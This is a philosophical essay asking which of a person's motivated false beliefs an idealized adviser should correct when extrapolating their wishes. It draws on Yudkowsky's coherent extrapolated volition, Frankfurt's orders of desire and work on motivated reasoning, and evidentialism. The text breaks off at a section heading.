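# Second-Order Endorsement as a Test for Which Motivated Beliefs to Correct

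## Motivated beliefs and the proposed criterion

People often ask for things that they would not ask for if they knew more. A patient with a viral infection might ask for an antibiotic, or an investor might tell a broker to buy shares in a company that went bankrupt that morning. Someone acting for such a person can follow the request or do what the person would want with better information. Several philosophers and some artificial intelligence researchers have tried to make the second option precise. A person's extrapolated volition is what they would want if they knew more, thought better and were more as they wish to be. The idealizer is whoever or whatever works this out, such as a theorist, an adviser or an AI system.

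To improve someone's knowledge, the idealizer has to decide which of that person's factual beliefs to replace. This is fairly easy for plain mistakes, but harder for beliefs that the person holds because of what they want, love or hate. One proposal for these cases is a test of second-order endorsement, which means endorsement of one's own desires and other motives. The idealizer corrects the belief only if the person, on reflection, would disavow the motive that keeps it in place.

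### What an idealizer does

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) is about what goal to give a superintelligent AI, but it explains the basic operation with a puzzle that involves no AI. Fred faces two boxes, exactly one of which holds a diamond. He wants the diamond, guesses that it is in box A, and asks a friend for that box. The friend knows that the diamond is in box B. She could tell Fred, open both boxes, quietly move the diamond to box A, or let him make his mistake and learn from it. Yudkowsky does not choose among these options, but he denies that she has helped Fred if she hands him box A and sees no problem because he asked for it. Fred wanted the diamond and chose box A only because of a guess. When he opened it, he would be disappointed and wish he had chosen differently. If he had known where the diamond was, he would have asked for box B.

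Fred's request depends on his desire for the diamond and his belief about where it is. The idealizer holds the desire fixed, replaces the belief with the truth, and works out what Fred would then choose, which is box B. The idealizer never needs an opinion on whether diamonds are worth wanting, which is why correcting facts can look like a neutral way to serve the person's own values.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the theory on a website about AI alignment, gives a more everyday example. A friend asks you for orange juice from the refrigerator. You find only lemonade and bring that instead, because you think your friend would want it if they knew there was no orange juice. You might be wrong, because even here the idealizer works from a model of another mind.

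Yudkowsky's formula includes not only knowing more but also thinking faster, being "more the people we wished we were", and having grown up farther together with other people. These improvements can make the result very different from anything the person would now recognise, so he grades extrapolations by distance, which is roughly how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are today. At short distance, Fred would readily agree once someone explained. At medium distance, he would need extended education and argument before the conclusion became obvious in retrospect, and at long distance, his present self would find it incomprehensible. The diamond is a short-distance case. Yudkowsky thinks human helpers should rarely go beyond short distance, partly because our predictions about one another are unreliable and partly because people are so prone to meddle in other lives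 "for their own good". If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a human helper should normally defer to him.

### Beliefs that have a motive

The diamond case is easy because Fred has no stake in box A itself and would be just as glad to learn that the diamond was in box B. Yudkowsky also describes a stubborn Fred who refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, yet would be indignant and bewildered to find box A empty. Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition "muddled", his word for wants that contradict themselves, but does not explain why Fred refuses. Perhaps Fred has boasted to his neighbours about box A, or his late father always trusted it. In that case, his mistaken belief is more than a guess, because something he cares about sustains it.

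Psychologists study the general phenomenon as motivated reasoning. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) defined motivation as "any wish, desire, or preference that concerns the outcome of a given reasoning task", a definition that later researchers have kept using. She distinguished accuracy goals from directional goals. Someone with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, while someone with a directional goal wants a particular one. A person can have both goals at once. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) write in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* that researchers mostly reserve the term "motivated reasoning" for cases in which the directional goal dominates and shifts the conclusion.

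A motivated belief is a factual belief that a person holds at least partly because of what they want or value. The motive is the desire, emotion, loyalty or value that helps sustain the belief. A motivated belief may be true or false. If a jealous husband is right that his wife is unfaithful, an idealizer has nothing to correct in that belief, however it treats the jealousy.

On Kunda's account, a wish shapes a belief by biasing the search for reasons to hold it. People cannot simply choose what to think. They try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer. A student who wants to believe that she will do well may recall more of her past successes than her failures, and may construct a theory about why her personality suits academic work. She does not notice that a different wish would have brought different memories to mind, so she has what Kunda, borrowing a phrase from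 Pyszczynski and Greenberg, calls an "illusion of objectivity".

Some of the evidence Kunda reviewed bears directly on this search. Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong led one group of subjects to see introversion as desirable and another to see extraversion as desirable, then asked them to recall their own behaviour. The first group produced more introverted memories and produced them earlier. Other findings are more ambiguous. When Ross, McFarland and Fletcher persuaded people that brushing their teeth was bad for their health, they reported having brushed less often recently than people who had heard the opposite. This looks like biased recall, but Kunda allows that the subjects may instead have changed their attitude to brushing without noticing and then inferred their past behaviour from the new attitude.

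There are also limits to how far a wish can shift a belief. In Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment, subjects told someone else that a boring task had been very enjoyable and a lot of fun. Afterwards they rated it at 1.35 on a scale whose top value was 5, up from an initial attitude of about −0.45. Their attitudes moved in the convenient direction but stayed well short of what they had said. Kunda concludes more generally that people come to believe what they want only as far as they can construct a reasonable-looking justification for it.

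If an idealizer asks a person why they hold a motivated belief, the person will usually give the justification and leave out the motive, because they see only the justification. The belief is also rarely pure invention, since the motive leads the person to select from real memories and evidence. The idealizer therefore has to estimate how much of it the person would still believe without the motive.

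That estimate is hard to make. Kunda was writing after sceptics in the 1970s had argued that apparently self-serving conclusions might follow from people's prior beliefs alone, without any influence from their wishes. Hutmacher and colleagues still list as one of three open questions in the field how to tell whether a measured bias comes from motivated reasoning or from some other process. They also describe uncertainty about which motive is at work. A coffee drinker who dismisses a study on the dangers of coffee may be protecting her enjoyment of it, or she may be protecting her picture of herself because coffee has become part of who she is. The difference matters for a test that depends on what she thinks of her own motives, since she might reject the first motive as silly and endorse the second.

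### Why the correction looks circular

The idealizer corrects a person's factual beliefs to find out what the person values. But some of those beliefs exist because of what the person values, and choosing which of them to correct seems to require judging those values first.

Suppose a mother believes, largely because she loves her son, that he did not commit the theft he was arrested for, despite overwhelming evidence against him. She asks a lawyer to put the family's savings into his defence. One could treat her belief as an error that stands between her and what she really wants, like Fred's guess about box A, or as part of how she loves her son, in which case she would not want to become someone who weighed the evidence coolly. To choose between these descriptions, the idealizer has to decide whether her love ought to have this much influence on what she believes, which it cannot settle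 by re-examining the evidence about the theft. That decision requires a judgment about her values, which the idealization was meant to uncover.

To predict what someone with a stubborn motivated belief would think if she knew more, an idealizer must choose how to model her reasoning. Yudkowsky's phrase "knew more", read plainly, suggests that the idealizer should correct every false belief, whatever caused it, and this view has a good deal in its favour. But if Kunda is right about the mechanism, the person will put the new facts through the same biased search as the old ones. Told about a fingerprint, the mother may remember a newspaper story about careless police laboratories. If the idealizer lets her love guide the search, her old belief may return with new supports. If it removes her love from the search, it has already decided that love should not be there. The choice does not arise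 for every motivated belief, because strong enough evidence will sometimes change a person's mind anyway, as the limits on wishful belief suggest.

The opposite policy, leaving every motivated belief alone, avoids passing judgment on love. But it would also count every convenient rationalization as a fixed part of what the person wants, even the rationalizations of a would-be murderer.

The idealizer lacks a way to sort motives without relying on its own opinion of them. The endorsement criterion tries to provide one by leaving the judgment to the person.

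### Frankfurt's orders of desire

The idea that people can judge their own desires is old, but the criterion takes its vocabulary from Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", which Watson (1982) reprinted in *Free Will*. Frankfurt wanted to know what distinguishes persons from other creatures. Many animals have desires and make choices, and some seem to deliberate, but he thought only humans can also want to have different desires.

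Frankfurt defines a first-order desire as a desire to do something or not to do it. Most people have many of these at once and act on only a few. He calls the desire that moves someone to act, or would move them if they acted, their will. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a certain desire. A second-order volition is a desire that a particular desire be one's will. Speaks (2009) gives an example in *Frankfurt’s compatibilist theory of free will*. Wanting to eat a bag of potato chips is a first-order desire, and it is my will if it gets me to eat them. Wishing that I desired celery instead is a second-order desire. If I want the desire for celery to govern what I eat, I have a second-order volition.

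The last two are easy to confuse, and Frankfurt separates them with an example. A physician who treats drug addicts wants to want the drug, because he thinks he would help his patients better if he knew what their craving was like. He has no wish to take it, and he may arrange things so that he could not take it even if the craving came. His second-order desire is real, but he does not want the craving to be his will. By contrast, a man who wants to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work must already have some desire to concentrate, since he could not coherently want that desire to move him if it did not exist. He is unhappy because he keeps acting on other desires instead.

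Frankfurt's best-known illustration concerns drug addicts whose bodies crave the drug equally and who all give in to it. The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain. Through this second-order volition he identifies with that desire and withdraws from the craving, so he can meaningfully say that the force that moves him to take the drug is not his own. To identify with a desire, in this sense, is to take it as one's own, so that acting on it counts as one's own doing.

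The wanton addict may have the same conflicting first-order desires but has no preference about which prevails. Frankfurt defines a wanton as any creature that has first-order desires but no second-order volitions. Wantons include animals and very young children, and adults can behave wantonly at times. A wanton addict may reason carefully and well about how to get the drug without ever asking whether he wants to be moved by his desire for it.

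The willing addict, finally, is delighted with his condition and would take steps to renew the craving if it began to fade. Frankfurt denies that his will is free, because the craving would move him whether he liked it or not. But Frankfurt holds that he still takes the drug "of his own free will", because his desire for it is effective both through the addiction and through his wish that it be effective. On this view, a person's attitude to a desire makes it their own, regardless of how strong it is or whether they can resist it.

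Frankfurt's addicts illustrate the verdicts an idealizer might receive about motives for belief. A person may hold a belief out of envy and wish that envy did not affect them, as the unwilling addict wishes his craving did not move him. Another may be glad that loyalty influences their view of a friend. A third may have no attitude to their motive, in which case the idealizer's question has no answer yet. These verdicts need not be moral ones. Frankfurt explicitly says that second-order volitions are only preferences, and that a person may form them capriciously or irresponsibly. He also allows for self-deception and conflict about second-order desires as well as first-order ones. Watson, in his introduction to the anthology, objects that a higher-order desire is merely one more desire unless the person identifies with it in turn, which threatens a regress.

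Frankfurt did not himself extend his account from desires to beliefs, and the direct ways of doing so do not look promising. *Desires and Beliefs* (2014), a philosophical paper on which attitudes count as a person's own, mentions two. On one, a belief is my own if I desire to have it. On the other, I must desire that the belief be effective in what I do. The paper finds neither very plausible. One reason for doubt is that I can hold a belief as fully my own, such as the belief that I am going bald, without wanting to hold it. The endorsement criterion instead concerns the motive behind the belief, not whether the person wants the belief. That motive is often a desire, which is the kind of thing Frankfurt's hierarchy was built for. The hierarchy still needs two adjustments, because the motive may be an emotion or a loyalty rather than a desire in the narrow sense, and because it sustains a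 belief, whereas Frankfurt's cases concern desires that move people to act.

### Fred and Steve

The closest early version of the proposal is in the same 2004 paper as the diamond example. Yudkowsky starts with a simple case in which Fred has a deeply repressed desire to murder Steve but consciously believes that murder is wrong. Killing Steve on Fred's behalf would not help Fred, even ignoring every other reason against it.

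In the harder version, Fred has decided to murder Steve and, when questioned, says that Steve hurts other people and needs to be stopped. He appears to be acting on a factual claim and a concern for others. Yudkowsky now lets the idealizer look inside Fred's mind, which no human adviser could do. The history of Fred's thinking shows that he wants to kill Steve because he hates him, and that his talk about protecting people is rationalization. But Fred also believes that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill, and he hopes one day to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates no one. The idealizer predicts that his wish to be free of hatred will grow stronger over the years, even after he learns that the celestial beings are a myth. An extrapolated Fred with less hatred repudiates the plan and is horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not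 include the decision to kill Steve, and he classes this as a medium-distance extrapolation.

The case rests partly on the reaction of the calmer Fred, which proves little by itself because almost any motive would fail such a test. If a father's love for his children were diminished far enough, he might well regret the years he spent on them, yet no one would conclude that his devotion was never part of what he wanted. Fred's existing attitudes are better evidence because he holds them while he still hates Steve. He already thinks that hatred is no reason to kill and wishes he were free of it. The detail about the celestial beings strengthens the point, because Fred's wish came with a false belief and survives the correction of that belief, so it does not depend on his ignorance.

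Yudkowsky generalises the thought in a clause of his formula, "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". He explains that a person's volition should take into account only the desires and aspects of their personality that they would want it to include. The clause also means that the idealizer must first ask whether Fred wants his hatred included in his volition, and only then work out what that volition is. Fred's hatred would be excluded at the first step, so it would not affect the second.

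Yudkowsky gives a reason to ask Fred even though almost everyone agrees that murderous hatred is bad. If an idealizer extrapolated compassion and left hatred out from the start, somebody would have had to decide that compassion was the positive emotion and hatred the negative one. He would rather have the extrapolation draw on people's own capacity to make that judgment than have the designers make it for them. The endorsement criterion is attractive for the same reason, since it is meant to keep the idealizer's own values out of the sorting.

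Arbital has a milder example related to the Steve case. You campaign to outlaw green shoes and are convinced that you do so out of kindness. If you could see a printout of your emotions, you would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and you would change your mind. The printout first corrects your belief about your own motives, which changes your mind about the campaign only because you disapprove of bitterness as a reason. A campaigner who approved of it would carry on. Arbital classifies the case under greater self-knowledge and self-control, and concedes that self-control raises the further question of which parts of the self should control which others.

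Neither source states a general rule about motivated beliefs. In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky applies the idea to Fred's decision to kill, which he excludes from Fred's volition. He does not judge the factual belief that Steve hurts other people, which may be true. His clause about what to include covers desires and aspects of personality but does not mention beliefs, so a rule for beliefs has to be extended from his treatment of Fred. He does not refer to Frankfurt either, though his remark that "we may want things we don't want to want" could summarize the 1971 essay.

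### The endorsement criterion

The extension applies only to beliefs that have a motive. An idealizer can correct Fred's guess about the diamond without consulting his deeper wishes, since only bad luck sustains it. But an idealizer may correct a motivated belief only if the person would disavow its motive on reflection. To disavow a motive is to judge that it should not have the role it has, or to wish that it did not. For example, suppose that Steve is harmless and that Fred's hatred has led him to believe otherwise.

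1. **Identify the belief.** The idealizer finds a factual belief that the evidence shows to be false or badly supported, and that makes a difference to what the person would want. Fred believes that Steve hurts other people, and he offers this as his reason for killing him.

2. **Identify the motive.** The idealizer looks for a desire, emotion, loyalty or value without which the person would not hold the belief, or would hold it much less firmly, on the same evidence. For Fred this is hatred of Steve. Fred's own account of his reasons is weak evidence at this step.

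3. **Put the motive to the reflecting person.** The idealizer works out what the person would say about the motive under a reflection condition, a specification of what they know and how they think when they give the verdict. Fred, aware that hatred lies behind his belief, judges that it should not play this part. The question leaves some room for interpretation, since he might disown the hatred altogether or only its influence on what he believes about Steve.

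4. **Correct the belief only on disavowal.** Fred disavows, so the idealizer may replace his belief with the truth about Steve and work out what he would want then. Had he stood by his hatred, as the willing addict stands by his craving, the belief would have to stay in place for the rest of the extrapolation. The same holds if he turned out to be a wanton about it and had no view, because the criterion permits correction only where there is a disavowal to point to.

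## What exactly the person must disavow

The criterion does not specify whether the person must disavow the motive, its effect on their beliefs, or the resulting belief. Fred's case does not expose this ambiguity, because he rejects both his hatred of Steve and its effect on what he thinks of Steve, and would presumably be glad to lose the false belief as well. The choice matters a great deal for the mother who believes, out of love, that her son did not commit the theft. She would be appalled to be asked whether she wished to stop loving him, but she might readily agree that love should not decide what she thinks about a theft. The idealizer will therefore replace her belief if it asks about the effect of her love, but not if it asks about the love itself.

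### From action to belief

Frankfurt's physician wants to have a craving without acting on it. Similarly, the mother can want to love her son without wanting that love to shape how she reads the evidence. She might also be glad that she believes he is innocent, or wish that she didn't, regardless of what caused the belief.

A more important difference is what the person can say openly. Frankfurt's willing addict can say that he takes the drug because he wants it, and everyone will understand this as his reason. The mother cannot in the same way say that her son is innocent because she loves him. *A New Argument for Evidentialism* (Shah 2006) traces this to a difference in how people deliberate. An action's appeal can move someone who is deciding whether to do it, but a belief's appeal cannot in the same way move someone who is deciding whether to hold it. Shah quotes an example from Richard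 Foley, who disagrees with him about reasons for belief. If someone promised you a fortune for believing that the earth is flat, you might agree that the belief would pay, but the promise would not persuade you that it was true.

People also do not usually decide to let a motive affect their beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception* describes Alfred Mele's account, on which a desire that something be true changes how a person gathers and interprets evidence without her intending to deceive herself. In what Mele calls "positive misinterpretation", she takes evidence to support a claim when, without that desire, she would easily have counted it against the claim. The mother might see her son's silence under questioning as the dignity of an innocent man, though in a stranger she would think it a bad sign. When the idealizer asks whether she stands by this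 influence, she has to judge a process that she did not choose and had not noticed, whereas the willing addict knows his craving well.

### Three questions for the mother

Suppose the reflecting mother learns that she would have thought another woman's son guilty on the same evidence, and that her love for her own son explains the difference. The idealizer could ask whether she disavows that love. She does not, and would be horrified to find it fading. If the test is whether she disavows having the motive, the idealizer leaves in place her belief in her son's innocence and her instruction to spend the family's savings on his defence.

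The idealizer could instead ask the mother whether her love should influence what she believes about the theft. Only this question distinguishes between mothers who love their sons equally but may disagree about that influence. One would rather know whether her son did it, because if he did, he needs a different kind of help and perhaps a different plea. Another thinks that a mother who weighed the evidence against her own child like a juror would be a worse mother, and she is glad she isn't like that.

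She may also disavow love's influence only in part. She may accept letting it tip her judgment when the evidence is close, but not letting it outweigh a fingerprint. An idealizer that followed her answer would correct her only partly, by working out what she would believe if her love counted only in close cases. If the evidence against him were overwhelming, she would probably then think him guilty.

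Finally, the idealizer could ask her about the belief itself, but that question is ambiguous, and neither reading is a good test of her motives. If it means "Is he innocent?", she will consult the same evidence with the same bias and say yes. If it means "Are you glad to believe this?", her answer will show how comfortable the belief is, but little about the motive behind it. She might wish she could stop believing, because the belief renews her hopes before every hearing, and still approve of the love and its influence.

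She might also reply that she has no belief about the theft and is only treating her son as innocent until the trial. In *Doxastic Deliberation*, Shah and Velleman (2005) count belief as one of several ways of regarding something as true, alongside assuming it and imagining it, and they allow people some latitude in deciding whether to treat a thought as a belief or a hypothesis. But someone who calls a thought a hypothesis should be willing to test it. In Shah and Velleman's example, a man says he is merely assuming the worst about his medical tests but shows no interest in getting the results, so others may suspect that he really believes the news will be bad. If the mother reads the prosecution's file with an open mind, she may have only a working hypothesis, in which case the idealizer has no belief to correct, although she will still spend the savings. If she refuses to open the file,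 she probably believes her son is innocent.

### Wanting it to be true and wanting to believe it

The mother's love may involve two easily confused desires. She wants her son to be innocent, and she may also want to believe that he is. Philosophers call the first a desire that *p* and the second a desire to believe that *p*, where *p* stands for any claim. Mele's account attributes the bias to the desire that *p*, while Dana Nelkin's 2002 paper on self-deception attributes it to the desire to believe that *p*.

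If the son is guilty, the mother's desire that he be innocent is already frustrated, whatever she believes, but her desire to believe him innocent can still be satisfied as long as she does not find out. Suppose a friend offers to show her a recording of the theft. She has some reason to watch it if she only wants him to be innocent, since it might clear him, but she has a reason to refuse if she wants to believe in his innocence whatever the truth is.

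Almost no parent would disavow wanting their child to be innocent. Parents would be more divided about wanting to believe in the child's innocence whether or not it is true, and the same mother might call that desire cowardice on one day and loyalty on another. Shah describes a husband who wants to believe that his wife is faithful whether or not she is. He remarks that people disagree about whether a comforting false belief is better than a painful true one, but nobody finds the husband's desire unintelligible. So if the criterion is whether a person disavows the desire, the result may depend on which desire the idealizer asks her about. She can't help much with that choice, because she sees her justification for the belief and not the desire that shaped it.

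Some motivated beliefs do not seem to depend on either desire. A jealous husband usually does not want his wife to be unfaithful, and it is odd to suppose that he wants to believe she is. In *Emotion and Desire in Self-Deception*, Mele leaves open that emotions sometimes bias belief without any motivation playing a part. The mother's love could work this way too, by keeping her memories of a gentle child vivid while the details of the charge fade. Neither desire would then be there for her to disavow, but she could still say whether she wanted the love to have this effect, which is an advantage of asking about influence. The idealizer needs to know that the love affects her belief, but does not have to settle the dispute about how.

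### People with no view of their motives

Some people will give no verdict on a motive, which makes them the counterpart, for belief, of Frankfurt's wanton. But a person who has never thought about a motive may still form a view when the idealizer raises it, and the criterion can use that view. The harder case is someone who considers whether they endorse the motive and does not care.

A shopkeeper might believe, mostly out of pride, that his failing shop will recover, and plan to put his pension into it. If he learns that pride supports his forecast but has no view on whether pride should affect forecasts, he has disavowed nothing. An idealizer following the criterion would therefore leave the forecast alone and conclude that he wants to invest his pension.

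That result is hard to defend. If the shopkeeper had reached the same forecast by misreading a column of figures, the idealizer would correct it without asking his permission, as it corrects Fred's guess about the diamond. The only difference is that pride produced the error. On Frankfurt's view, people make a desire their own by identifying with it, and the shopkeeper has not identified with his pride. A rule that protects his belief therefore gives his pride an authority he has not granted.

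One could reverse the default and let the idealizer correct a motivated belief unless the person endorses its motive. This handles the shopkeeper sensibly, and it is less intrusive than it may sound, because the idealizer changes the belief in a model of what he would want and need not change the belief he actually holds. The reversed rule is harder to apply to a small child, who cannot yet reflect on motives and so can neither endorse nor disavow them. Since the child has no attitude to follow, either default would express the idealizer's own policy. As it stands, the criterion allows no correction for either the shopkeeper or the child.

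### The argument from transparency

The shopkeeper gives no verdict, but one argument holds that everyone else's verdict is settled in advance. It starts from a feature of belief that Shah (2003) tried to explain in *How Truth Governs Belief* and that he and Velleman later called transparency. When I ask myself whether to believe that it is snowing, the question immediately becomes whether it is snowing, and my answer to that settles what to believe. I do not also need to remind myself that it is good to believe truths. Imagining is different, since I can decide to imagine that it is snowing without looking outside.

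Shah and Velleman explain transparency by a standard they find in the concept of belief, namely that a belief is correct if and only if it is true. Anyone who asks whether to *believe* something has already applied this standard, and so considers only whether the claim is true. In his 2006 paper, Shah rejects two rival explanations. The first is that we all want our beliefs to be true. Shah objects that the deceived husband might want to save his marriage more than he wants true beliefs, yet he still cannot decide whether his wife is faithful by asking what would save the marriage. The second is that, as a matter of psychological fact, only evidence causes human beliefs, so anyone who wants to form a belief has to look at the evidence. Shah objects that people do not make this inference when they ask themselves what to believe, and that the premise is false because wishful thinking sometimes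 influences beliefs.

Applied to the mother, the argument runs as follows.

1. When she asks herself whether to believe that her son is innocent, she can answer only by working out whether he is innocent.
2. Something is a reason for her to believe it only if it could move her to that belief by serving as a premise while she works out the answer.
3. Her love is not evidence about who committed the theft, so it cannot serve as a premise.
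4. Her love is therefore no reason for her to believe that he is innocent, and once she recognises that it sustains her belief, she must reject it as a ground.
5. Under the criterion, the idealizer makes the reflecting person aware of the motive. So whenever the motive is not evidence, she recognises this and rejects it as a ground.
6. If rejecting a motive as a ground counts as disavowing it, she disavows the motive of every motivated belief she has, and the idealizer may correct all of them.

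The first four steps follow Shah's case for evidentialism, the view that only evidence can be a reason for belief. He supports the second step by arguing that the function of reasons is to guide people, and that a consideration cannot guide someone as a reason if she could never come to believe or act by recognising it as one. The last two steps extend the argument to the criterion, which neither Shah nor Velleman discusses.

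Shah and Velleman do not deny that passions affect belief. They say only that any such influence must be "unacknowledged" when someone deliberates about what to believe. This is a problem for the endorsement criterion, because a motive can affect what people conclude as long as they do not treat it as relevant, and the idealizer begins by drawing their attention to it. If the argument succeeds, the criterion amounts to correcting every false belief, and asking people what they endorse is unnecessary.

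*Belief Without Evidence*, a 2005 post on a philosophy blog, criticises transparency as true only on an artificially narrow idea of deliberation about belief. It proposes instead that a person who attends to one of her beliefs must think that she has adequate evidence for it. This principle would apply to the mother even if she already has her belief and so is not deliberating. If the principle is right, the mother who attends to her belief will point to careless police laboratories and will not offer her love as a substitute for evidence.

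The explanation of transparency is one of several weak points in the argument. *Truth as the Standard of Correctness for Belief* (2011), a seminar handout on Shah's work, compares belief with chess. The rules of chess determine whether moving my bishop to a certain square would be correct, but I may have some reason to break them this once. Similarly, the mother could accept that a belief in her son's innocence is correct only if he is innocent and still ask whether to hold it. The handout suggests that Shah could reply by replacing "correct" with "what one ought to believe". Accepting the standard would then settle whether to hold the belief, but someone who thinks there are practical reasons for belief would not grant that the concept of belief contains this "ought".

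The third step is also open to dispute, because the mother may think that her love is evidence, since a mother knows her own son. Shah considers Bob, who thinks that whatever is good for him is probably true, and who therefore treats the benefits of a belief as evidence for it. According to Shah, Bob has accepted a bad principle about evidence rather than believed for a practical reason. The mother's principle is better than Bob's, since people who love someone often do know them well, but it may still mislead her about this theft. In that case she has a second mistaken factual belief, about how reliable her love is as evidence, and her love may sustain that belief too. The idealizer would then have to apply the criterion again before it had finished with the first belief.

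But the most serious weakness is in the sixth step. Rejecting love as evidence does not commit the mother to wishing that it had no influence on her. Shah himself distinguishes what to believe, on which only evidence bears, from what belief to bring about, which is a practical matter. He concedes that if the ethics of belief were about the second question, his opponents "would win hands down", and he knows of no compelling argument that truth is always more desirable than happiness or virtue. The mother can therefore agree that her love proves nothing about the theft and still want it to keep influencing her judgment of her son. Transparency does not settle whether she wants this, because that is a practical question.

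Rejecting a ground for a belief may not even remove the belief. Shah and Velleman describe a nervous passenger who concludes through reasoning that the plane will not crash but finds that he still believes it will. They call this irrational but not impossible. The mother could likewise decide that her love proves nothing and go on believing in her son. If she wanted to remove her love's influence, she might well need an idealizer to work out what she would think without it.

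### Practical reasons for belief

Philosophers who accept practical reasons for belief would object to the argument earlier, at its second step. William James, in "The Will to Believe", defended believing in line with one's passions in some cases where the evidence is insufficient. In a passage that Shah quotes, James imagines a man who, in the company of gentlemen, believes no one's word without proof and so misses the rewards that a more trusting person would earn. James thinks that someone who demands proof of the gods may likewise miss the only chance of meeting them. Shah answers that if trust leads to an experience of God, that experience is the evidence, and the decision to trust was a practical step towards getting it. Similarly, a son whose mother trusts him may tell her things that he would not tell the police, and what he tells her may be evidence. But James's defence helps this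 mother less, because it covers cases where the evidence leaves room for belief, and the evidence against her son is overwhelming.

In *No Exception for Belief*, Rinard (2017) makes the bolder claim that the same standards of rationality apply to beliefs as to wearing a raincoat or mowing the lawn, a principle she calls Equal Treatment. If it is rational to be in a state when it has the highest expected value, then a belief with the highest expected value is rational even against the evidence. She imagines a birthday present with three buttons. One takes you to a rainforest in Costa Rica, one plays an album you like, and one makes you believe in an afterlife, which a book about happiness recommends but your evidence strongly contradicts. She argues that if the first two results are rational, the belief can be too.

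Her more ordinary cases are easier to accept. A patient with a dangerous illness knows she is more likely to survive if she believes she will. An athlete knows he performs better when he is confident of winning. Couples promise to stay together knowing that about half of marriages like theirs end in divorce, and some philosophers think a sincere promise requires believing that one will keep it. In each case, going somewhat beyond the evidence can seem reasonable. On Rinard's account, evidence matters as much as it does because true beliefs usually serve people's purposes better than false ones, so a rational belief will usually match the evidence. She compares someone who always follows the evidence to a singer who always sings on key, which is the right policy until a tyrant threatens to torture him unless he sings off key.

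Shah describes a case much like the afterlife button, in which a pill gives Bob the belief that God exists. He accepts that Bob may reason his way to taking the pill, but denies that Bob has reasoned his way to the belief, because his reasoning concludes in an intention to take the pill. Rinard would judge the resulting belief by its value, as she would any other state. They disagree about whether that value is a reason for believing, but both allow that someone can ask whether to bring the belief about, which is close to what the idealizer asks the mother. An idealizer working with a model of her mind can keep or remove a belief as easily as Rinard's machine can install one. It asks her whether she wants her love to keep the belief there, so it does not matter that she could not hold or drop the belief at will.

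Even if Rinard is right, the mother need not endorse the influence of her love. Her belief may keep up her spirits and her son's, but it also puts the family's savings at risk and may lead them to turn down a good plea bargain, so its expected value could be low. Some motivated beliefs will therefore fail on practical grounds even under Equal Treatment.

*Believing for Practical Reasons* (2019) notes in its abstract that existing replies to evidentialists have a weakness, because they assume that people can believe something without evidence. Motivated believers are rarely in that position, since on Kunda's account they think they have good evidence.

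### Loyalty and friendship

The mother might reject talk of value altogether. If asked why she gives her son the benefit of the doubt, she is more likely to say that she owes it to him than to mention the benefits of optimism. Simon Keller (2004) and Sarah Stroud (2006) have defended a similar thought about friends. In *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief*, Cusimano and Lombrozo (2020) cite both for the idea that a belief supported by the evidence can be disloyal, because people ought to think well of those close to them. If so, a person's friends may treat evidence about that person differently than strangers would, without being at fault. Cusimano and Lombrozo mainly study what ordinary people think of beliefs like the mother's, but they also distinguish two ways loyalty might justify them.

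Loyalty might change how much evidence is enough. A loyal friend would then need a lot of evidence to believe something damaging and only a little to believe something good. This is largely compatible with transparency, because the friend still considers only evidence, and her loyalty affects how much of it she requires. Shah and Velleman allow something similar, since they think the harm an error would do can be a reason to keep testing a claim before settling on a belief. A mother could say openly that she would need more evidence than this to believe her son is a thief. But a higher standard for believing him guilty only gives her a reason to suspend judgment, not to believe he is innocent, and overwhelming evidence would meet even the higher standard.

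Alternatively, loyalty might weigh directly against the evidence, so that a friend should sometimes think better of someone than the evidence supports. Cusimano and Lombrozo place Stroud's view here. It conflicts with evidentialism because it treats the moral value of a belief as a justification in its own right. Shah would reply that someone who asks whether a belief would be virtuous is no longer asking what to believe. Even if that is right, virtue still matters to the endorsement criterion, because the idealizer wants to know whether the mother stands by her love's influence, and she can reasonably answer on grounds of virtue. The argument from friendship may therefore fail to show that loyalty is a reason to think someone innocent, yet still show why a decent person might refuse to disavow its influence. Cusimano and Lombrozo also found that people sometimes recommend such beliefs to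 others, so the position is not confined to philosophers.

### Which reading survives

The criterion faces a dilemma. Suppose first that the idealizer corrects a motivated belief only if the person disavows having the desire behind it. A woman finds a lump and, because she badly wants to be healthy, believes it is harmless and decides not to see a doctor. She will never disavow her desire to be healthy, so the idealizer must leave the belief alone and conclude that she does not want an appointment. Much wishful thinking comes from desires that nobody would give up, such as wanting to be well or wanting one's children to be safe. The idealizer would therefore correct beliefs that come from hatred or envy, which people often wish they did not feel, but leave most other motivated beliefs in place.

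Suppose instead that the criterion is whether she accepts the desire as a ground for her belief. She will say no, since wanting to be healthy is no evidence that she is. If the argument from transparency is right, everyone who sees such a motive clearly will give the same answer, so the answer can't determine which motivated beliefs to correct. The woman with the lump gets her appointment, but the idealizer also corrects Rinard's patient, whose optimism improves her chances, and the loyal mother, who would want to keep her faith in her son.

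The best reading avoids both results by making the test a practical question: would the person, on reflection, want this motive to affect what she believes about this matter? The woman with the lump would say no, because her hope could lead to her death. Rinard's patient, who has the same desire to be well, may say yes because her hope helps her. Mothers may give different answers, and one mother may accept some influence but reject more. This reading also fits the definition of disavowal, which concerns a motive's role. Because the question is practical, transparency does not determine the answer.

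Still, someone who says yes is in a strange position. Pascal, as Shah quotes him, advised people who wanted to believe in God to take holy water and have masses said until belief came naturally. They could plan this openly, but by the end they would have to see the belief as true, not just useful. The mother who endorses her love's influence is in a similar position. While she reflects, she may see that only her love supports the belief, and then she may be unable to hold it. She could then approve only of having held it before the idealizer asked.

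## What people say about their own biased beliefs

The practical effect of the endorsement criterion depends on how often people would disavow their motives. For a long time, the psychological evidence seemed to suggest that they often would.

### The bias blind spot

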